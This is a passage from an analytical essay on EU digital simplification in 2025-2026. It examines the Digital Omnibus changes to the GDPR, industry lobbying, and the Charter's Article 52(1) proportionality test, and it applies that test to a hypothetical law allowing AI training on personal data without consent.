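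Objections to the new approach also come from outside rights groups. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, published an analysis accusing the Commission of lowering its standards to legitimise shortcuts it was already taking. Saravakos (2026), in *Speed Over Substance*, a briefing for a network of free-market think tanks, argues that the main problem with EU laws is their poor quality rather than their number. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, supports simpler rules but asked the Commission for stronger evidence and more democratic scrutiny in *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026).

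The complaint about scrutiny is the best supported of the four, though it would not be enough to overturn the Digital Omnibus in court. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (C-482/17, 2019), a case about firearms, the Court of Justice held that legislators may act without an impact assessment in particular circumstances if they have enough other information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The quality of that information would be important in any challenge to the GDPR changes.

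### Who had a say

The evidence that industry had more influence is also strongest for Omnibus I. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, combined legislators' meeting records with companies' lobbying positions and found that closed-door consultations gave too much weight to large companies and to those with links to the United States. Anjinho likewise found that the Commission had not sought a broad and balanced range of views on Omnibus I. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity and one of the complainants, argues that the Commission's "reality checks", meetings about how rules work in practice, favour big lobbies over civil society.

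No comparable count exists for the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission invited public comments for four weeks in September and October 2025. Its list of subjects included cookies, data-sharing laws, the reporting of security incidents and the AI Act. It left out changes to the GDPR's definition of personal data and its rules on access requests, which are among the changes that now worry privacy groups most.

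Open consultations don't guarantee balanced participation either. Of the 288 responses to the Commission's consultation on Better Regulation, 122 came from companies and business associations. Non-governmental, environmental and consumer organisations and trade unions sent 86, including four from consumer organisations. Anyone could respond, so these figures reflect who has the staff to write submissions.

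The clearest sign of industry influence on the Digital Omnibus is the Council's decision on 18 June 2026 to remove the article on browser signals, which would have let people refuse tracking once for all websites. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles by the German news site netzpolitik.org, calls it the only article in the package not mainly for companies' benefit, and links its removal to intensive lobbying. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, names Google as the lobbyist responsible. Nineteen digital rights groups then wrote to the EU institutions asking them to restore the article. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reports that the groups consider it the only real simplification in the package.

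Lobbying that comes before a decision did not necessarily cause it, and Germany and France had economic reasons of their own to oppose the signals. Industry also failed to persuade the same governments to accept the narrower definition of personal data. The claim of unequal influence is well founded for Omnibus I and plausible for cookies, but unproven for the Digital Omnibus as a whole.

### The campaign against the package

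The widest protest came on 19 November 2026, exactly a year after the Commission published its proposals. *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by the French human rights league (LDH), contains an open letter from civil society groups, consumer associations, trade unions, academics, companies and individuals. The signatories argue that the GDPR changes would considerably weaken the rights to data protection and confidential communications, and that the race for AI data has become a pretext for deregulation. They add that reopening well-established legal concepts would make the law more complicated and less certain.

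The technologist Robin Berjon develops that last objection in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*. He supports simplification and thinks a few provisions achieve it, but that a larger number would work against the Commission's own aims. In his view, people and companies invest in a market when they can rely on its rules and protections, so good regulation is a condition of competitiveness. The argument applies well to the change to the definition of personal data, since companies would have to work out again which of their records the GDPR covers. It applies less well to AI training, where a clear permission would give developers more certainty, whatever its effect on everyone else.

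Trade unions are mainly concerned about access requests. According to Turki, the European Trade Union Institute's researchers expect weaker data rights for all workers in the EU, not only for the Uber drivers who have used such requests. An employee who suspects she has worked unpaid hours can now ask her employer for the digital record of her shifts. Under the Commission's text, the employer could try to refuse by calling her request an abuse.

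The German employers' confederation, the BDA, sees the same requests differently. In *Making GDPR access rights workable in practice, reducing the burden on undertakings* (2026), it complains that employees make "strategic" requests for years of accumulated data, which tie up staff and money and often overwhelm small firms. Both sides may be right about the facts, since a request can be expensive to answer and still reveal unpaid wages. But the employers complain mostly about volume, which legislators could address by letting a company ask an employee to specify which records she needs, without making her motive a reason for refusal.

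Wolters Kluwer's commentary questions whether anyone should have expected the GDPR and the AI Act to protect workers well, since both follow a logic designed for consumers. This is a more awkward question for the unions because it suggests that defending the GDPR will not be enough, though it doesn't excuse weakening one of the tools workers have.

Other campaigners have focused on the Council's article on AI training. In the ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), European education unions urged governments to reject it because it would let large technology companies train AI on the data of students and teachers. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". He overstates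 the effect, since the balancing test for legitimate interest would still apply. His organisation noyb makes the stronger point, also reported in *Digitaler Omnibus*, that the Council's article would mainly help American companies. If so, Europeans would give up some control over their data without gaining much competitiveness.

### Has protection really fallen?

The Commission denies that it is trading rights for growth. *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), from the Society for Computers and Law, summarises its argument that the new definition of personal data would reflect existing case law, and that clear rules would encourage AI development in Europe while keeping it under the GDPR. Small organisations would also have fewer formalities. A local sports club, for example, would have to tell its members less about how it uses their data when the risk is low.

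The Commission also points to its enforcement record. Its November 2026 summary, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, describes enforcing digital law as a priority alongside simplifying it. The three DSA fines support this, although enforcing one law does not make up for weakening another.

The claim that protection stays the same is true of some proposals, such as the sports club's shorter notice, from which members lose very little. But the package as the Commission proposed it would weaken protection by narrowing the definition of personal data and adding grounds for refusing access requests.

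Many business groups make the opposite complaint, that governments have given up on reform. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv wrote in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* (June 2026) that the Council had abandoned the ambition to simplify the GDPR. It expected companies to face more uncertainty, depend more on non-binding guidance and see authorities apply the rules more restrictively. Later that month, in *Näringslivets uppmaning till medlemsstaterna*, published by Svenskt Näringsliv, Swedish business asked governments to stop the proposal and return to its original ambition. *Business supports the Commission's continued focus on better regulation* (2026), a statement by BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, welcomes the wider programme but objects that it has delivered too little of what companies need.

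*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry calls the reform too slow, while digital rights groups say it goes too far. Both sides can be right about different provisions, so their dissatisfaction does not show that the EU has found the right balance. But the business complaint is good evidence that companies did not get everything they asked for, since an industry that had captured the process would hardly ask governments to halt it. The complaint was more accurate in June than it is now, because the Council's October position restored the article on AI training.

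### New protections

The EU has also added protection since 2024. The clearest example is the AI Act's new bans on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, but the legislators added them, so they are little evidence of the Commission's priorities.

The Commission launched the Digital Fitness Check, a review of the EU's digital laws, with the Digital Omnibus and took comments until 11 March 2026. SCL reports that the review is meant to "stress test" how well the laws deliver on competitiveness and to examine their coherence and combined effect. Such a review could help everyone by revealing wasteful duplication, but it is not designed to show where people need more protection. The Commission has also made digital law one of 12 areas for its "regulatory deep cleaning" in 2026 and 2027, so further cuts are more likely than additions.

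The Digital Fairness Act is better evidence that competitiveness policy has not set rights aside. The Commission proposed it in November 2026, and it would put new duties on companies during a campaign to reduce them. It is mainly a consumer law, but its rules against manipulative design would also protect people's freedom to decide what they share and how they spend their time online. The Parliament and the Council have only just received the proposal, so it binds nobody yet, and the companies that fought the browser signals will have plenty of time to try to weaken it.

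On this evidence, "set aside" is too strong for the EU as a whole, because the Parliament and the Council have rejected several of the Commission's cuts and the Charter still applies to the rest. The phrase comes closer to describing the Commission between early 2025 and late 2026. The Commission's priorities matter especially because the other two institutions depend on it for proposals. They can restore a safeguard that the Commission proposes to cut, as they did with the registration of AI systems, but they can only ask it to propose a new AI Liability Directive.

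## Whether rights should be weighed against the market

Supporters and critics of the competitiveness agenda both say they want a balance between rights and the market, but they often mean different things. Balancing can mean weighing one Charter right against another, as when a court decides whether a newspaper's freedom of expression outweighs a politician's right to keep health details private. It can also mean limiting a right for the sake of economic growth, for example by giving everyone less privacy. Nobody has a right to economic growth, so this weighs a right against a policy goal.

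EU law does not rule out limiting rights for the sake of economic growth. Under the official explanations of the Charter, the general interests that can justify limiting a right include the EU's aims in Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union, one of which is a "highly competitive social market economy". But such a limit still has to pass the test in Article 52(1) of the Charter.

Recital 4 of the GDPR describes data protection as "not an absolute right", a phrase that people who want looser rules often quote. As Raffiotta points out, the same sentence requires the right to "be balanced against other fundamental rights". The recital names the freedom to conduct a business among those rights, but not growth or competitiveness. It therefore supports weighing a company's rights against a user's, but not weakening data protection simply to raise Europe's output.

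### Article 52(1) step by step

The article's two sentences, reproduced in FRA's *Article 52*, a page by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, set six conditions for limiting a right:

1. A law must provide for the limit and be clear and precise about how far it goes.
2. The limit must respect the essence of the right.
3. It must genuinely serve a general interest that the EU recognises, or protect other people's rights.
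4. It must be suitable, meaning capable of achieving that aim.
5. It must be necessary, so no less intrusive measure would work equally well.
6. It must not be excessive, so the benefit has to justify the harm to the right.

Only the last condition involves weighing. In the 2015 *Schrems* judgment that ended Safe Harbour, the Court of Justice found that letting public authorities read electronic communications on a general basis compromised the essence of the right to privacy. It didn't go on to ask whether the security benefits were large enough.

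Koen Lenaerts, the Court's president, defends this approach in *Limits on Limitations* (2019), writing that Europeans' core values are "not up for balancing". Gunnar Thor Petursson, in a chapter of the book by Engel and colleagues, finds that the Court increasingly checks the essence first, but he calls the essence test "somewhat of a black box" and would prefer judges to weigh the interests openly. Orlando Scarcello, in *Preserving the essence of fundamental rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter*, also argues against treating the essence as absolute. The dispute affects few commercial uses of data, because the Court rarely finds that a measure has damaged a right's essence. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, for example, it found the essence intact but struck the directive down as disproportionate.

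All six conditions apply to the limit rather than to the right itself. Whoever limits a right has to show that the limit is justified, and if the evidence is missing, the right prevails. A woman who wants a company to leave her messages alone does not have to prove that her privacy is useful. This burden of proof is fair because legislators choose the measure and can study its effects beforehand, while the people it affects may be too few to win a vote.

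The Court enforced this burden in its 2010 *Schecke* judgment (C-92/09). EU rules required governments to publish online the names of everyone who received certain farm subsidies and the amounts they received. The Court annulled the rules as they applied to individuals, because nothing showed that the institutions had considered a less intrusive method, such as publishing names only above a certain amount. Some form of publication might well have been lawful.

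The GDPR places a similar burden on companies. Under the 1995 directive, someone who objected to a company's use of their data had to show compelling grounds. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, they need only give reasons related to their situation, and the company has to show compelling grounds for continuing.

### What business freedom weighs

The Court reviews some limits on rights more strictly than others. In *Digital Rights Ireland* it allowed legislators little discretion because the interference with privacy was serious. Legislators have much more room to limit the freedom to conduct a business, as a dispute over football illustrates.

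In 2009 the pay-television company Sky bought exclusive rights to show Europa League matches in Austria. An EU directive let other broadcasters make short news reports about such events and capped what Sky could charge them at the extra cost of giving them access to its signal. The Austrian body hearing the dispute asked the EU Court of Justice whether this cap violated Sky's rights. In *Sky Österreich* (C-283/11), excerpted in FRA's *CJEU* (2013), the Court held that Article 16 of the Charter protects freedom of contract and free competition. But it found that because the article is worded differently from those on other freedoms, authorities may limit business through "a broad range of interventions" in the public interest. It concluded that the legislators were entitled to put the public's access to information ahead of Sky's freedom of contract.

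*The freedom to conduct a business and the right to receive information*, a note on the case, points out a remarkable difference between the ruling and the case law of the German and Austrian constitutional courts. Judges who apply similar tests can therefore give business freedom quite different weights.

Business freedom prevailed in *Scarlet Extended* (C-70/10). SABAM, a Belgian society that manages copyright, wanted the internet provider Scarlet to block illegal file-sharing. According to FRA's *CJEU* (2011), the filter would have covered all communications and all customers, as a preventive measure, for an unlimited period and entirely at Scarlet's expense. The Court rejected an order with all these features. The National Law Review quotes its objection to making a provider install a "complicated, costly, permanent computer system". The Court added that the filter might infringe customers'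 rights to data protection and information, according to an extract in vLex's *Judgment of the Court*. Scarlet's interests and its customers' rights therefore both weighed against the copyright holders' property rights.

Rights and market interests were on opposite sides in *Google Spain SL and Google Inc v Gonzales* (2014). Mario Costeja González wanted Google to stop linking his name to old newspaper notices about a property auction to recover his debts. The Court reasoned that searching for a person's name produces a structured overview of their life that the searcher could hardly have assembled otherwise. It held that "merely the economic interest" of the search engine's operator could not justify such a serious interference with that person's rights.

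According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Court held that privacy and data protection also override, "as a rule", the public's interest in finding the information, unless, for example, the person has a role in public life. This part of the judgment is harder to defend, because receiving information is also a Charter right and nothing in the Charter ranks it below privacy. The Court's treatment of Google's profits is more convincing, although the judges did not discuss Google's rights under Article 16.

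Together, the cases show that business freedom is a real right that can outweigh an open-ended, expensive duty. It carries less weight when a rule is narrow and protects other people's rights, and a company's profits alone cannot justify a serious intrusion into private life. None of the cases settles how much privacy legislators may give up to benefit the economy as a whole.

### Training AI without consent

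Suppose the EU passed a law that let companies train AI on personal data without consent, as long as people could object. The Council's October mandate contains a similar article. noyb believes the article would make AI training automatically lawful, while Cornelißen describes it as resting on legitimate interest. The hypothetical law here is the broader kind, a general permission.

The law would clearly limit the rights to privacy and data protection, because companies would use people's data for a purpose those people did not choose. The lack of consent would not in itself make the law invalid, since Article 8 of the Charter also allows processing on another legitimate basis laid down by law. But the law would have to define its scope, and a permission for anything done "in the context of AI", the wording noyb criticises, could cover almost any modern software.

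The essence of both rights would probably survive if companies trained only on public posts. Training on private messages comes closer to what the Court condemned in *Schrems*, although a model that learns patterns from messages differs from an official who can read them. People would also need access to a court, because the same judgment held that leaving them no legal means to see, correct or erase their data violates the essence of the right to judicial protection.

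Legislators could name a legitimate aim, such as better medical software or a stronger European AI industry. *Google Spain* does not prevent this, because it concerned one company's economic interest, not a public aim.

The law would probably be suitable too, because a measure only has to contribute to its aim, and legal certainty for developers would do that. However, if noyb is right that American companies would gain most, the law might be suitable for improving AI but not for making Europe more competitive.

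A general permission would most likely fail the necessity condition. According to noyb, the Council's article would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and messages they typed decades ago. Legislators would have to explain why developers need all this data. They could instead exclude private messages and children's accounts, or make companies give notice and wait before training. They could also require consent where companies can easily ask for it, such as on a social network whose users log in every day. Asking is much harder for a developer that collects pages from the open web.

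A less intrusive option counts as an alternative only if it works about as well, so developers could argue that each exclusion of training data makes their models worse. This argument is weak for private messages, because several companies have already promised Ireland's data protection authority not to train on the ones their AI agents can read.

If the law passed the necessity condition, a court would weigh the remaining harm against the benefit, and much would depend on the right to object. According to noyb, the Commission proposed an unconditional right, but the Council's text merely refers to the existing right in Article 21, which a company can override if it has compelling grounds.

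A general permission would therefore probably fail the test. A law limited to public posts, with notice in advance and an unconditional right to object before training starts, would probably pass. Several factual findings could change either result:

| What a court would need to know | Finding that favours the law | Finding that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| How well the alternatives work | Models trained with consent or on synthetic data are much worse | They are nearly as good |
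| What a finished model reveals | Users can almost never extract personal data from it | Users can make it reproduce names, addresses or illnesses |
| Whether objections work | Most people hear in time, and companies remove their data | Most people find out after training, when removal is impractical |
| Who benefits | New companies and public services that could not exist otherwise | Mainly companies that would have trained their models anyway |

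Researchers could investigate all of these, but the legislators have little evidence so far, and noyb complains that no fundamental rights assessment preceded the proposal. Because the legislators carry the burden of justification, gaps in the evidence would count against them. Even so, the Court would be more likely to interpret the Council's article narrowly than to annul it, because the reference to legitimate interest would let judges keep the case-by-case weighing. Legal disputes would then be about each company's training data.

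### Rights as limits on the market

noyb's campaign reflects the view that rights limit what governments and companies may do, and are not one interest among others. Its founder, Max Schrems, objects that under the Council's text AI companies' profits "would typically trump" privacy.

The best argument for this view is that individuals lose when the harm to them is weighed against small gains to many others. A gain of one euro each for 450 million people looks larger than almost any harm to a single person. The woman in the *Russmedia* case would lose that calculation, and rights exist partly to prevent anyone from making it. In *The (In)Effectiveness of EU Data Protection*, Gentile adds that a fundamental right lets people scrutinise those who hold their data, and that many attacks on data protection mirror a broader movement against human rights. Her example is an abandoned British bill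 that would have reduced data protection to a set of procedural rules.

Gentile also acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that critics see data protection law as applying to everything and everyone. A plumber's customer list, for example, contains personal data. If every use of such data were subject to an absolute limit, ordinary business would stop, so somebody has to decide which uses are acceptable.

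The absolute core of a right can also protect companies against other people's claims. In *Alemo-Herron* (C-426/11, 2013), a private company had taken over a London council's leisure services. The staff's contracts tied their pay to agreements that public employers negotiated without the company having a say. The Court held that binding the company to later pay deals could harm "the very essence" of its freedom to conduct a business. Petursson criticises the judges for not weighing the workers' side at all.

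The view of rights as limits correctly holds that whoever restricts a right must justify the restriction. But it goes too far if it means that courts should never weigh a right against anything else, because Article 52(1) of the Charter plainly allows such weighing.

### Has Europe given protection too much weight?

Raffiotta accepts that rights protection and market-building both deserve weight, but thinks the EU systematically favours rights such as privacy over economic ones. He wants regulators to explain in their guidance how they have weighed data protection against freedom of expression and business freedom. When several readings of a law respect rights equally, he would choose the one that makes innovation easier.

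Raffiotta's most persuasive point is that duties may each be proportionate but together be excessive for a small company. A court that reviews one law at a time can easily miss this. He is also right that authorities should state their reasoning, since a company can't challenge a balance that nobody has explained.

His evidence of a bias is weaker. He cites the two *Schrems* cases, but the main threat to privacy in them came from American surveillance, not from business. He also uses *Google Spain* as an early sign of the EU's preference for privacy, and later as proof that outcomes depend on context. Business freedom carries less weight partly because Article 16 of the Charter recognises it only "in accordance with" EU and national law.

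To show that protection is given too much weight, one would also have to compare its costs with its benefits. Economists have found fairly modest costs for most companies, and nobody has put a reliable value on the benefits. Raffiotta would like the GDPR to mention innovation and economic growth explicitly. That would give companies a new argument in court, but judges would still have to decide how much growth justifies a given loss of privacy.

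### Dependable rights as a condition of the market

Berjon argues that protection and competitiveness do not conflict, because companies invest where they can rely on the rules. Where the rules are unreliable, large incumbents gain an advantage because they can absorb the cost of uncertainty. In his view, the GDPR, despite its faults, has brought Europe closer to a single market in which companies can trust the rules on data.

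He applies this reasoning to the new grounds for AI training. A start-up would have to work out what those grounds allow, while a large company could leave the question to its lawyers. The permission would also be worth most to the companies that already hold the most data. By contrast, he supports the browser signals that the Council removed, because they would simplify compliance and help media companies that depend on advertising.

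Berjon also questions whether the savings are worth it. He cites a Commission estimate that all the omnibus packages together, not only the digital one, would save less than €12 billion a year in administrative costs, or about 0.07% of the EU's economic output. He adds that such estimates leave out a security risk. If the GDPR no longer covered much of the data that advertisers trade, hostile states could buy it more easily and use it to track soldiers and politicians.

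Berjon's argument is the most useful one for a negotiator, because someone who cares only about growth could accept it. But it makes protection depend on economic results. If a study found that weaker privacy rules attracted more investment, the argument would support weaker rules, while someone who sees rights as limits would not have to change position. Dependable rules also need not be strict, since companies can plan around a lax rule that never changes. The GDPR gave companies two years to prepare, but advertising still became more concentrated afterwards. Clear rights may help a market work well, but they do not guarantee that small companies will thrive.

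### Consolidating the laws

If many of the conflicts come from badly coordinated laws, the EU could avoid some of the weighing by writing better ones. In his article for the *BioLaw Journal*, Raffiotta proposes several reforms:

- The same terms, such as "small company", would have the same meaning in every digital law.
- There would be fewer authorities, with clearer coordination between them.
- Every new digital proposal would undergo a "coherence test", with a public table of its overlaps with existing laws.
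- Some burdensome duties would expire or face review after a set time.
- The Commission would become the only central interpreter of the digital laws, taking over that role from the EDPB.

Simpler rules could save companies money without anyone losing a right. When an AI system leaks personal data, for instance, the company may have to notify both a data protection authority and a market surveillance authority. A single shared notification would give both the same information. Clearer laws also help people who want to use their rights, because few of them can work out which of several authorities should hear their complaint.

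A single digital code can't remove a conflict between the laws' aims. It would still have to specify how much sensitive data a company may hold to check its software for bias. Raffiotta himself suggests exemptions where the GDPR's duty to hold as little data as possible clashes with AI developers' need for large datasets. Such exemptions would settle the conflict in the developers' favour, which goes beyond coordinating the laws. His plan for the Commission would also conflict with the Charter's requirement of independent supervision.

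The coherence test is the best of his proposals, and the Commission could adopt it without waiting for a new code. The public table would be more useful if it separated duplicated paperwork from duties that conflict because they have conflicting aims, since any change that reduces what people can demand would still have to pass the test in Article 52(1).
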